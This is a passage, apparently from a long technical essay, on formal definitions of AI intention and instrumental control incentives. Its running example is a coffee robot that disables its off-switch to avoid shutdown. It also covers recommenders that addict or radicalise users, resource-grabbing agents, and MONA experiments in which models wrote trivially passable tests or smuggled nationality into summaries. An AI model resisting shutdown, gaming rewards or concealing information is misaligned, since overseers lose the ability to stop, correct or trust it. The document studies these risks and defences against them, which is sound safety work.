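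The result is harder to accept because a tiny change in the penalty for disabling the switch can reverse it. If the penalty is 0.299, disabling the switch yields 0.701 and leaving it alone yields 0.7, and a coffee robot that disables it intends to stay on. If the penalty is 0.3, both options yield 0.7, and a robot that still disables the switch intends nothing relative to leaving it alone, even though it breaks the same switch and its survival leads to the same coffee.

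The same thing happens when an agent chooses badly. If disabling the switch carries a utility penalty of 0.4, it yields 0.6, and a robot that does it anyway has passed over a better alternative. The inequality holds from the start, so the robot again intends nothing relative to leaving the switch alone, even if it breaks the switch methodically. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid some such cases by counting an action as intended only if no other action has a higher expected utility. Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't require the agent's policy to be optimal, but it explains a choice only where the policy beats the alternative in the agent's own model. Under this definition, a trained system that resists shutdown out of habit, at a net loss by its own utility function, would not intend to stay on, but an operator would still have to deal with the resistance.

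## Means, side effects and precautions

Philosophers and courts argued about intention long before anyone defined it in a causal model, and their cases are a good check on the formal definitions. Most of these cases depend on whether a person caused an outcome as a means to an end or only knew it would happen. The same distinction separates a machine that escapes human control in order to keep running from one that escapes it as a side effect of doing something else.

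### Anscombe's question

Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) shaped the modern debate, held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that calls for the agent's reason. In the coffee robot's case, we can ask "Why?" repeatedly. The robot is holding wire cutters to cut the wire to the off-switch. It would cut the wire so that pressing the switch will not stop it. Being stopped matters because a robot that is off delivers no coffee. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, points out that these answers come in the reverse of the order in which an agent reasons from its end to its means. The robot would start with the coffee and work back to the wire cutters.

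The counterfactual test produces the same series without anyone having to question the robot. When somebody is going to press the switch, the robot has no need to cut the wire if any one of these steps is certain to happen anyway. The two approaches also agree about idle behaviour. Anscombe allowed that a person can act intentionally for no particular reason, and under the formal definition an agent that is indifferent between its options intends no outcome.

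Intending a harm differs from doing it intentionally in the case of a man who is paid to pump water into a house and carries on after learning that the water is poisoned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. Under the counterfactual test he also does not intend it, since he would still pump for his wages if the inhabitants were certain to be poisoned anyway. The test concerns only the intention *with which* he acts, so if an investigator finds that an AI system did not intend some harm in this sense, people may still be right to say that the system did the harm intentionally.

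### Plans and the two bombers

Many philosophers have tried to explain intentions as combinations of desires and beliefs, an approach Michael Bratman calls reductive. Bratman holds that intentions are parts of plans and commit a person in a way that desires do not. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives the example of someone in London who intends to fly to Los Angeles tomorrow. She cannot also intend to fly to Shenzhen tomorrow, though she may want to visit both cities. Her intention also means she has to work out how to get to the airport, and if the airline cancels her flight she will look for another. In Bratman's terms, the intention rules out incompatible options, prompts reasoning about means and guides her efforts.

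In Bratman's best-known example, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes, two pilots both want to win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a great deal but decided that the military gain outweighs their deaths. On the common-sense view, only Terror Bomber intends to kill the children.

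The three roles of an intention explain why. Suppose the town is about to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to find out where the children are going and change his target, and he has reason to avoid alarming the town beforehand. Strategic Bomber doesn't need to follow the children and might welcome the evacuation.

The counterfactual test gives the same result. Suppose that, for each pilot, weakening the enemy is worth 10, the flight is worth −1, and the children's deaths are worth −2. Flying is then worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 to either of them, and staying at base is worth 0. If the children were certain to die anyway, staying at base would be worth 10 − 2 = 8 to Terror Bomber, because the terror would weaken the enemy without him. He would then stay at base, so he intends their deaths. Staying would be worth −2 to Strategic Bomber, so he would still fly and does not intend their deaths.

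Terror Bomber intends the deaths, although he dislikes them as much as Strategic Bomber does. English law also treats means as intended, even when the person dislikes them. Ashton cites a 1960 case about a man who bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though he was campaigning against corruption.

Rozeboom's *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* sets out a puzzle about Strategic Bomber, who considered the deaths and decided to go ahead. If a decision covers everything the person has weighed, and if people intend whatever they decide on, then he intends the deaths after all. Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz reject the first assumption, and Bratman rejects the second. Structural causal influence models fit Bratman's answer better. In these models, the agent compares policies by their total expected utility,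 which includes every consequence, but the definition of intention counts only some of those consequences as intended.

### Describing the means more narrowly

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that even Terror Bomber may not need to intend any deaths. His plan only requires the children to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. It would work just as well if they were hiding in deep shelters and the enemy government did not know. He could therefore claim that he intended only the appearance of death.

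Philosophers call this the closeness problem. The deaths seem too close to what Terror Bomber intends for his excuse to be acceptable, but it is hard to say what "too close" means. The coffee robot could have a similar excuse. It needs only a gap of a few millimetres in a wire, so one might say it intends the gap but not the loss of human control.

A causal model solves part of the problem. Suppose the bombs kill the children, news of the deaths convinces the enemy, and the enemy surrenders. Adding "the children seem dead" to this chain does not remove the deaths from it. If the deaths were certain, the appearance and the surrender would follow, so Terror Bomber still intends the deaths. His excuse works only if the model has a different structure, for example if the sight of the ruined school convinces the enemy whether or not anybody was inside. The deaths then lie on a separate branch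 that does not lead to the surrender, and the definition treats them as a side effect.

The correct shape depends on how the enemy finds out. But the definition uses the agent's own model, and an agent that wanted to avoid blame would have reason to favour the second shape. An investigator therefore needs evidence of how the agent actually represents the situation.

One way to test such an excuse is to imagine the narrow outcome without the harm and see whether the plan would still work. In Bennett's example, the plan would still work if the children survived in the shelters. The robot's excuse fails this test because cutting the wire helps the robot only if people can then no longer stop it. If an engineer had installed a hidden second switch, people could still stop the robot after it cut the first wire. Their inability to stop it is therefore part of the robot's means.

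### Ashton's requirements

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts have always done more than report on inner mental states when they find intent. Courts infer it, impute it and sometimes treat it as a useful fiction, in order to allocate blame and manage risk. The argument responds to an objection a lawyer might raise, that machines have no minds and so cannot intend anything. Ashton also starts from criminal law, reasoning that courts will probably have to deal with harmful algorithms before legislatures pass statutes on them.

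Ashton's 2021 preprint lists twelve requirements for a definition of intent that could apply to algorithms, and the version published in 2022 lists seven. Ward and colleagues claim that their 2024 definition meets all seven except the sixth, but their claims about two of the others need qualification.

| Requirement | What it means | Does the 2024 definition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge of causal effect | An agent can intend only results of its actions that it foresees | Yes |
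| 2. Foreseeable, not likely | A long shot can still be intended | Yes |
| 3. Subjective judgement | Foresight and causation depend on the agent's own beliefs | Yes |
| 4. Independence from success | A failed attempt can involve the same intent as a successful one | Yes if the agent was mistaken, less clearly if it was unlucky |
| 5. Means-end consistency | An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary steps it takes towards it | Yes |
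| 6. Indirectly intended side effects | Some foreseen side effects count as intended although the agent does not want them | No |
| 7. Commitment | An agent intends the results of future actions only if it is committed to those actions | Yes, in a limited sense |

Two of Ashton's examples show the difficulty with the fourth requirement. In one, a man who wants to destroy a plane buys a fake bomb from undercover police. He believes it can explode, so his model contains settings in which it does. Under the 2024 definition, he intends the explosion in those settings. In the other, the bomb is real but unreliable, and it happens not to go off. The man's beliefs are correct, and his model includes settings in which the bomb fails. No explosion occurs in those settings, so he cannot have intentionally caused one, and his intention can be found only by looking at settings that did not occur.

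On the seventh requirement, Ward and colleagues argue that choosing a policy commits an agent to its future decisions. A policy specifies what the agent will do in each situation it may meet, but Bratman's traveller is committed in a further sense, because she does not reconsider where to fly every time she looks at a map. The 2024 definition covers only models with a single decision, so the agent has no later chance to reconsider its plan.

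### Oblique intent

The sixth requirement comes from cases in which the law does not excuse people for side effects. In an example from the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, a man places a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Under English law, this can be enough for murder. Since the case of *R v Woollin*, judges have told juries that they may infer intent from such side effects only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal law, has a similar category for harm caused "knowingly", which it ranks just below harm caused "purposely".

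Counterfactual definitions exclude the passengers' deaths from what the agent intends for the same reason that they exclude Alice's car. In Ashton's worked example, the payout is worth 100 to the plane's owner, going shopping is worth 1, and the deaths are worth k, a negative number. Planting a bomb that is certain to work is worth 100 + k. If the passengers were certain to die anyway, going shopping would be worth 1 + k, so the owner would still plant the bomb.

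The informal definition in Ashton's preprint has the opposite fault. It allows an investigator to infer that an agent aimed at a result if some other available action was less likely to cause it. The owner could have gone shopping, which would have been much less likely to kill the passengers, so the rule makes their deaths directly intended. It also makes almost any foreseen side effect the agent could have avoided directly intended, which leaves very few cases of oblique intent.

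Ashton's formal version of oblique intent adds a separate test to the 2018 definition. Suppose an agent takes action a with the intention of bringing about outcome o. It obliquely intends a side effect s if either of these holds:

- P(s if the agent does a) > C
- P(s if the agent does a, given that o occurs) > C

Here P is the probability according to the agent's own beliefs, and C is a threshold between 0 and 1 that stands for "virtually certain". The variables that describe the side effect must differ from those the agent directly intends to affect. Neither condition uses the agent's utility function, so a court could apply the test without working out how much the agent cared about the side effect.

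The second condition covers plans that are unlikely to succeed, so that a bomber cannot reduce his guilt by using a less reliable bomb. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, and the first condition is not met. But the owner gets his payout only if the plane explodes, so the passengers are certain to die if his plan succeeds. He therefore obliquely intends their deaths.

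The formal version is too broad in another way, because its first condition requires only that the side effect be present if the agent acts, not that the action make any difference to it. A robot that makes coffee in a kitchen where the off-switch broke last week would therefore obliquely intend people's inability to stop it. Ashton's informal definition avoids this by requiring the action to cause the side effect. The formal version needs the same requirement, perhaps by comparing what happens with what would have happened under another action.

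The choice of variables also affects what counts as obliquely intended. In an example that Ashton takes from the legal scholar J. C. Smith, a father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will seriously injure the child but that the fire would kill. Smith argues that a person whose purpose is to avoid a result should not be held to have obliquely intended it. If one variable records how badly the child is hurt, the father directly intends to affect that variable, and the formal test does not apply to it. If the model has a separate variable for a broken leg, he obliquely intends the broken leg.

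A high threshold also excludes risks that are small on each occasion but large in total. A side effect with a 1 per cent chance per run is far from virtually certain, but the chance that it happens at least once in a hundred independent runs is about 63 per cent. The law deals with such risks through recklessness and negligence, which depend on what counts as a reasonable risk. Reasonableness is harder to write into an algorithm because it requires an outside standard that may change.

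### Two ways to lose control of a robot

The distinction between means and side effects can be applied to people's ability to stop the coffee robot. The calculations in the rest of this section are new, and they apply the published definitions to numbers invented for illustration.

In the original example, the robot disables its switch because a person may press it. Suppose instead that nobody would ever press the switch, and that the robot can choose between two coffee machines. The better one is in another building, where nobody could reach the robot to turn it off. Using it is worth 0.9, and using the nearby machine is worth 0.6. The robot goes to the other building, and people lose the ability to stop it, as they do in the original example.

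| | Disables the switch | Goes to the better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of the robot's choice | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility of the alternative | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility of the alternative if people could not stop the robot anyway | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Loss of human control | intended | side effect |

The robot that disables its switch would have no reason to disable it if people were already unable to stop the robot. It therefore intends that they cannot stop it, at least in the setting where somebody presses the switch. The robot that goes to the better coffee machine gains nothing from being out of reach. If people were unable to stop it in the nearby kitchen too, it would still make the trip for the better coffee. However, it obliquely intends the loss of control under Ashton's test, because it knows the trip is certain to cause that loss.

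People are equally unable to stop either robot, but the two cases call for different remedies. An engineer could fit a radio-controlled off-switch that works in both buildings. The robot that went for the better machine would have no reason to tamper with this switch, since nobody is going to use it. The robot that disabled its first switch would have the same reason to disable the radio switch, if doing so took little enough effort.

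The classification is less stable than it looks in the table. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody would press the switch if the robot stayed nearby. If the nearby machine were certain to make equally good coffee, staying would be worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, still less than 0.9. Staying would be worth 0.9 only if the robot were also safe from the switch. The better coffee and the loss of control now form a minimal set, so the robot intends the loss of control in the setting where somebody would have pressed the switch.

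Yet the robot would go to the other building even if people there could stop it just as easily, because the trip would then be worth 0.891, compared with 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 for staying. The loss of control adds a small benefit, which the definition counts as one of the robot's reasons for going, but the definition does not measure the benefit's size.

The result changes again if the better coffee is worth 0.95 but the trip subtracts 0.05, so that going is still worth 0.9. If the nearby machine were certain to make equally good coffee, staying would be worth 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, and the robot would stay. The loss of control is therefore a side effect again. Reporting only "intended" or "not intended" would hide that these cases are almost the same. It would be more informative to report how much the robot's preference for its choice would shrink if the choice left people able to stop it.

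### The precaution nobody needed

Suppose the robot in the original example disables its switch, and nobody presses it that day. Most people would say the robot obviously intended to disable the switch. It did so to protect itself in case someone pressed it.

Under the 2018 definition, the robot intends to affect the switch, because it would leave the switch alone if the switch were certain to be broken anyway. The definition does not distinguish between settings, so this holds whether or not anybody presses the switch.

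Under the 2024 definition, the robot intentionally breaks the switch only in the setting where somebody presses it, because the minimality condition excludes the setting where nobody does.

The same thing happens with the unreliable bomb. The owner needs the bomb to be on the plane only in the settings where it explodes. If police find it unexploded, the 2024 definition implies that he did not, in that setting, intentionally cause a bomb to be on the plane. This conflicts with temporal consistency, a requirement in Ashton's longer list. Under that requirement, whether someone intended a result should depend on what was true when he acted, and the owner did not then know whether the bomb would go off.

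This matters for AI safety because an agent may acquire power mainly as a precaution. It might keep spare money, backup copies or extra computing capacity against threats that rarely arise. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will press the off switch, and disabling the switch lowers the robot's payoff by 0.005. The expected payoff is 0.995 if the robot disables the switch and 0.99 if it doesn't, so it disables the switch every time. In the 99 per cent of cases where nobody presses the switch, the definition implies that the robot did not break it intentionally, even though it did so only to protect itself against a press. Someone who investigated these cases one at a time would therefore almost always wrongly conclude that the robot did not intend to disable the switch.

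A defender of the 2024 definition could reply that, to find out what the robot is trying to do, the investigator should instead ask whether there is *any* setting in which it intends the switch to be broken. Ward and colleagues proved a link between the two definitions that guarantees such a setting exists, and the answer is the same on quiet days as on others. On this view, the setting-by-setting result tells us only which events the robot brought about for a reason that actually applied.

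This is a good reply for someone deciding whether to deploy the robot, since the whole policy matters to that decision. It also fits how courts have treated some conditional intentions. In *Holloway v. United States*, a man accused of carjacking argued that he did not intend to kill, because he would have harmed the drivers only if they had refused to hand over their keys. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence, although Ashton notes that other courts have accepted similar ones. The robot's plan to survive a press is conditional in the same way, and the robot had that plan even though nobody pressed.

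People can also judge an intention that has not been carried out. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin argues that forming an intention for the future is itself an act that affects the person who forms it and others, and that it can be morally assessed as an act. The robot's precaution likewise affects people even if nobody presses the switch, because they no longer have one that works.

The reply is less convincing when the question is about a particular event. The robot had already broken the switch, rather than planning to break it if someone pressed it. Ashton quotes the legal scholar John Child's view that intentions about present conduct and results are always unconditional, and that only intentions about future conduct are conditional. On that view, the robot's intention to break the switch was unconditional.

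One possible repair is to account for what the agent knew when it acted. An outcome could count as intended in a setting if the agent's decision made a difference to the outcome in that setting, and if the agent intends the same outcome, under the 2024 definition, in some setting it could not distinguish from this one when it chose. The broken switch on a quiet day meets both conditions, because the robot broke it and could not tell whether a press was coming. The bomb found on the plane also meets them.

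This rule would still exclude lucky outcomes. If the spy's signal fails to arrive and the submarines sail into the minefield by chance, his choice of signal made no difference, so he did not intend them to go there. The rule also excludes the robot's staying on when nobody presses, because it would have stayed on anyway. It would remove the odd distinction between the owner's press and the visitor's as well. The robot cannot tell in advance who will press, and its decision keeps it on in either case. Since it intends to stay on if the owner presses, it would also intend to stay on if the visitor does. The rule agrees with intuition in these examples, but it would need testing on harder ones, especially where an agent has several precautions and any one would have been enough.

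## Having an incentive to control something and intending to control it

Designers often want to know what a system might try to do before they build it. At that stage, analyzing incentives is more useful than analyzing intentions, because an incentive is a feature of the decision problem, and anyone who knows the problem can look for it. An intention, in the sense defined above, is a feature of one agent's policy in that problem, and there is not yet a policy to examine.

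### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* for models with a single decision. A variable X carries such an incentive, given what the agent has observed, if for every optimal policy there is some decision d such that

E[U with X as under d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is total utility, and both averages assume that the agent follows the optimal policy in question. The phrase "with X as under d" describes a nested counterfactual, in which X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen d, while everything else still follows from the agent's actual decision. If the two sides differ, part of the decision's effect on utility passes through X.

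When Ward and colleagues restate the definition, they explicitly require the test to hold for "some" decision d. No variable could pass if the test had to hold for every d, because nothing changes when d is the decision the agent makes anyway.

In the off-switch model, the coffee robot's only optimal policy is to disable the switch, which gives an expected utility of 0.9. To test whether the robot has an incentive to control the switch, let d be the decision to leave it alone, which would keep it working. The test combines a working switch with everything else that follows from disabling it, including the cost of 0.1. The robot then gets 0.9 if nobody presses the switch and −0.1 if the person does, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (−0.1) = 0.6. This differs from 0.9, so the robot has an incentive to control the switch.

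*Value of control*, an older concept from decision analysis, is easy to confuse with this one. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could get more expected utility by choosing that variable's function as well as its own policy. The table compares the two concepts and also shows what the robot intends.

| Variable | Best result if the robot could also set the variable | Result of disabling the switch, with the variable as if the robot had left the switch alone | Value of control? | Incentive? | Intended? |
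|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 1.0 | 0.9 | yes | no | no |
| Switch | 1.0 | 0.6 | yes | yes | yes |
| Robot on or off | 1.0 | 0.6 | yes | yes | yes |
| Coffee | 1.0 | 0.6 | yes | yes | yes |
| Cost of disabling | 1.0 | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |

The press has value of control because a robot that could stop the person from ever pressing would leave the switch alone and get a utility of 1.0. The robot has no incentive to control the press, because its decision does not affect it. The robot does have an incentive to control the cost of disabling the switch, although it does not set out to incur that cost. The definition only requires the two sides to differ, so it covers effects that lower the agent's utility as well as effects that raise it.

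Everitt and colleagues describe the instrumental control incentive as a refinement of value of control, limited to variables that the agent can influence. This is right for graphs but not for every model. Suppose the robot can disable the switch without penalty. It then gets 1.0, the maximum. Value of control measures how much more an agent could get by setting a variable directly, so the switch has none. The robot still has an instrumental control incentive on the switch, because it would get only 0.7 if the switch worked.

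### What a graph can establish

These calculations require the full model, with every function and probability, but the arrows alone determine whether an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues say that a graph *admits* an incentive on X if at least one model with that graph has the incentive. They prove that this is the case if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility variable.

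The soundness half of the theorem is that no incentive can exist without such a path. If no path leads from the decision to X, X has the same value whatever the agent decides, so replacing it with its value under d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to utility, changing X cannot change utility.

The other half, completeness, is that for every such path, there is a model in which the agent has an incentive to control X. The proof constructs a model where the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is always 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it has under decision 0, utility would be 0, so the agent has an incentive to control X.

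Ward and colleagues prove two matching theorems about intention. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome of a variable X under some policy, then the graph contains a directed path from the decision through X to utility. Without that path, guaranteeing the outcome would add nothing to the value of an alternative, so no minimal set would include it. Conversely, every graph with such a path has a model, policy and setting in which the agent intends the outcome. The proof again uses a chain in which the decision fixes each later variable. An agent whose decision produces the highest value at every step intends that value of X, because guaranteeing it would make the opposite decision just as good.

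A missing path therefore rules out both an incentive and an intention, whatever the numbers are, while a path that is present shows only that some choice of numbers would produce them, and the actual numbers may not. The off-switch graph has a path from the decision through the switch to the value of the coffee. If the probability of a press were zero, the path would still be there, but there would be no incentive to control the switch. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a graph also doesn't help compare the strength of different incentives.

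This analysis assumes that the causal graph is correct. Everitt and colleagues give an example of two diagrams that fit the same probabilities under every policy, although only one has an arrow from X to utility. Observing outcomes under each policy would not show which diagram is correct, so an analyst who wrongly chose the one without the arrow would miss the incentive. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that builds an influence diagram from a causal graph and a description of how much value each variable contributes. Variables that contribute no value of their own, such as the off-switch, get no value node, but the paper warns that they may still matter instrumentally. An analyst who simplified a diagram by deleting all such variables would remove most of the possible subgoals.

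### Where intention and incentive differ

Because the two pairs of theorems share a criterion, Ward and colleagues conclude that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals, which Everitt and colleagues had formalised as incentives. The theorems establish that the same graphs permit both intention and incentives, but not that the same models or agents have both, and small examples show that the two can differ. The calculations that follow are new and use invented numbers.

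Suppose now that the arsonist regrets some of the damage. The insurance pays him 10, and he loses 1 if his neighbour's car burns. Starting the fire is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to him, and not starting it is worth 0.

| Variable | Starting the fire, with the variable as if he had not | Incentive (differs from 9)? | Not starting the fire, with the variable as if he had | Intended (at least 9)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
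| Payout | −1 | yes | 10 | yes |
| Car | 10 | yes | −1 | no |

The arsonist has an incentive to control what happens to the car because he would be better off by 1 if it survived the fire. He would move it out of the way if he could do so for less than 1. But the car's destruction is not part of his reason for starting the fire. If the payout and the car's destruction were both guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 9, but guaranteeing the payout alone is enough, so the pair is not minimal.

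Incentives would still not match intentions if we counted only variables like the payout, whose removal lowers the arsonist's utility. This would exclude the car, because sparing it raises his utility, and also the cost of disabling the switch. But suppose instead that he dislikes the car and gains 1 when it burns, and that the effort of starting the fire lowers his utility by 2. Starting it is again worth 9, and sparing the car would lower this to 8, so the car would now count. However, a guaranteed payout would make doing nothing worth 10, so the payout alone explains his choice, and he does not intend the loss of the car.

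An agent can also intend to control something it has no incentive to control, if several strategies do equally well. The video recommender example shows this if comedy and drama are equally popular and we add a variable for whether the user becomes addicted. Only addictive material causes addiction. An addicted user watches anything, while other users watch only what fits their preference. Matching the preference and always showing addictive material both still yield 1, and always showing comedy yields 0.5.

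A recommender that always shows addictive material intends the addiction. Compared with always showing comedy, it intends users who prefer drama to become addicted, because guaranteeing their addiction would make the comedy policy worth 1. Compared with always showing drama, it intends the same for users who prefer comedy. (As before, it intends nothing compared with matching preferences.)

Yet there is no incentive to control addiction in this model, because the definition requires addiction to make a difference under *every* optimal policy. Matching preferences is also an optimal policy, and under it users watch whether or not they are addicted.

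The absence of an incentive here depends on an exact tie. If an addicted user were worth 1.01, always showing addictive material would be the only optimal policy, and there would be an incentive to control addiction. But the example shows that finding no incentive means only that at least one optimal policy does not depend on addiction. Training may still produce one that does.

The mismatch can arise without a tie. Suppose the coffee robot's switch has two wires and works only if both are intact, and the robot's pliers always cut both at once. Disabling the switch is still the only optimal policy, and it yields 0.9. If the first wire stayed intact, cutting the second would still disable the switch and yield 0.9, so the robot has no incentive to control the first wire. The same reasoning applies to the second. But the robot intends to cut both, because if either wire were certain to be cut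 anyway, leaving the switch alone would yield 1.0. An analyst who checked each wire separately would miss the incentive, but could find it by examining the switch itself or treating the two wires as one variable. The same could happen with a system that protects itself in several ways at once.

An agent that does not follow an optimal policy can also have an incentive without a matching intention. Suppose a coffee robot leaves its off switch alone even though disabling it would serve its goal better, perhaps because it never tried the switch during training. The decision problem is the same as before, so there is still an incentive to stay on. But the robot does not intend to stay on, because disabling the switch is already the better option without any guaranteed outcome. The incentive is still a reason to monitor the robot, since further training could lead it to discover the benefit of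 disabling the switch.

An instrumental goal is ordinarily understood as something that a particular agent pursues, so intention is closer to it than incentive is. Intention is also broader than an instrumental goal, because the agent intends the coffee as well as the means of getting it. An incentive is better understood as a warning about what optimisation may produce.

### Removing the path

The criterion that the two concepts share is most useful for design. If no path runs from the decision through a variable to utility, there is no incentive to control that variable, and an agent whose own model has the same graph does not intend to affect it. A designer who removes every such path does not need to know which of the two concepts matters more.

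Everitt and colleagues apply this to the algorithm that recommends posts and could gain clicks by changing its users' opinions. They propose rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user instead of for actual clicks. The algorithm then gains nothing by changing opinions, but it still has an incentive to show posts that the user would like. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. One way to do this is to train it on posts offered individually, so that its predictions exclude the effects of earlier posts.

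In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this approach into a general method. They developed it for parts of the world they call *delicate*, which are easy to harm by deliberate action and hard to specify a reward for. A person's political beliefs may be delicate, since it could be unethical for a designer to rank them. In other cases, the designer could specify a reward but not enforce it, because the agent might alter the mechanism that delivers it. The law may also forbid the reward, for example if a trading system would earn more by moving a market price.

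A path-specific objective includes only those effects of an action on utility that do not pass through the delicate variables. For each action a, the agent calculates

E[U if the agent does a, with Z as under ā]

where Z stands for the delicate variables and ā is a default action. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the default action, and a policy for any later decisions.
2. Forecast how the delicate variables would develop after the default action.
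3. Work out the utility of each available action, using the forecast values of the delicate variables in place of the values that the action would really produce. Everything else responds to the action as usual.
4. Choose the action with the highest result.

Step 3 contains the same kind of nested counterfactual as the definition of the incentive. The delicate variables have the same values whichever action the agent considers, so the agent cannot gain by influencing them.

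In the coffee robot example, suppose the switch is the delicate variable and leaving it alone is the default. Each action is then scored as if the switch still worked, so the robot leaves it alone, which yields 0.7, rather than disabling it, which yields 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The designer does not have to work out how large a penalty would deter the robot, because the robot no longer gains anything by disabling the switch.

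The result depends on which variable the designer protects. If the robot can also lock the kitchen door for a penalty of 0.2, doing so still yields 0.8, because it keeps the robot on by a path that does not go through the switch. A better delicate variable is whether the robot is on or off. The robot then counts as off whenever the person presses, so leaving the switch alone yields 0.7, disabling it yields 0.6 and locking the door yields 0.5.

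An agent trained in this way can still respond to changes in the delicate variables. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route gives a reward of 1 and a short route gives 10, but a person blocks the short route, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, including an accidental push by the agent, the agent will use the short route. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, such accidents raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

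For the forecast in step 2, Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would happen under a default policy that people trust. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate variables usually change, or assume that they stay the same. The forecast must not depend on the action under consideration, because that dependence would restore the path the designer removed.

Experiments alone cannot in general determine these quantities when effects last for more than one step. The calculation combines delicate variables from one course of events with everything else from another, and nobody can observe both courses of events. A simulator can calculate the combination, but outside a simulator the designer needs further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues list other practical difficulties, such as drawing the causal graph and measuring variables such as a person's beliefs.

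### Influence that remains

Removing an agent's incentive to control something does not stop the agent from influencing it. The robot that went to another building for better coffee had no incentive to put itself out of reach, so a path-specific objective that protected people's ability to stop it would not change its choice.

Farquhar and colleagues observed this kind of remaining influence in a simulated content recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The most successful recommenders periodically replaced the least successful. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service. Compared with ordinary scoring, path-specific objectives led to smaller changes in preferences and reduced accuracy only slightly. Preferences still changed because simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random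 recommendations had some effect. Accurate recommendations had a larger effect because they kept showing users the same topics.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that an agent with no motive to affect it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. One bad outcome can show that a variable is unstable, but proving that one is stable seems hard. Side effects can also be systematic. If the articles a user finds most interesting would also radicalise that user, a recommender will radicalise people without any incentive to do so.

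Removing a path can even make a side effect worse, because the agent also loses any reason to prevent it. Suppose the regretful arsonist can dig a firebreak that saves the car, at a cost of 0.5. He will dig it, because he then gets 9.5 instead of 9. Now suppose a path-specific objective treats the car as delicate, with an undamaged car as the default. Starting the fire is then worth 10 without the firebreak and 9.5 with it, so he no longer digs it. A designer should therefore check whether the agent's existing incentive is to harm the variable or to protect it.

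### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the paths from an action to reward that run through later steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise the sum of its rewards over many steps, so an early action can be worthwhile because it makes cheating easier later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead trains the system to maximise only the immediate reward for each action, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

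The safety argument for MONA uses the graphical criterion. When a MONA system chooses an action, no path leads from that action through later states or rewards to what the system is maximising, so it has no incentive to control them. The theorem in *MONA* also states that an ordinary system does have an incentive to control all later states and rewards. A graph alone shows only that such incentives are possible, but the safety argument needs only the claim that a MONA system has no such incentive.

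In three test environments, ordinary training produced multi-step cheating, and MONA did not. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA, it earned less training reward but did better on separate, more thorough tests.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, and a system trained with it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving an action. The system may still pursue a multi-step plan that training did not reward. MONA also reduces performance, because the system will not learn a good strategy if its overseer cannot see why it is good.

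The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a model that rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected them. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision. In one version, they based the approval on the decision that a frozen copy of a model made after reading the rewritten text. This made the reward depend on the later decision again, so the system could earn more reward by influencing that decision. It learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants.

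## Subgoals that most final goals would share

The coffee robot example involves one agent with one final goal, but a claim of convergence covers many agents and final goals. Bostrom's informal thesis does not specify which goals count or how much weight each one gets, and an exact version of the claim would have to specify both.

### Resources from a region the agent ignores

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) look for conditions under which any agent would pursue a subgoal, instead of weighing goals. Their model universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it has put there, and its actions may produce more resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region, and it follows the best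 available strategy.

Suppose the agent does not care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where people live. It may still be able to act there in ways that recover the resources they use, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a strategy a "cheap lunch". They prove that if the resources it yields would let the agent do better in the other regions than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region the agent does not care about. An agent that cares slightly about the region will do the same if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

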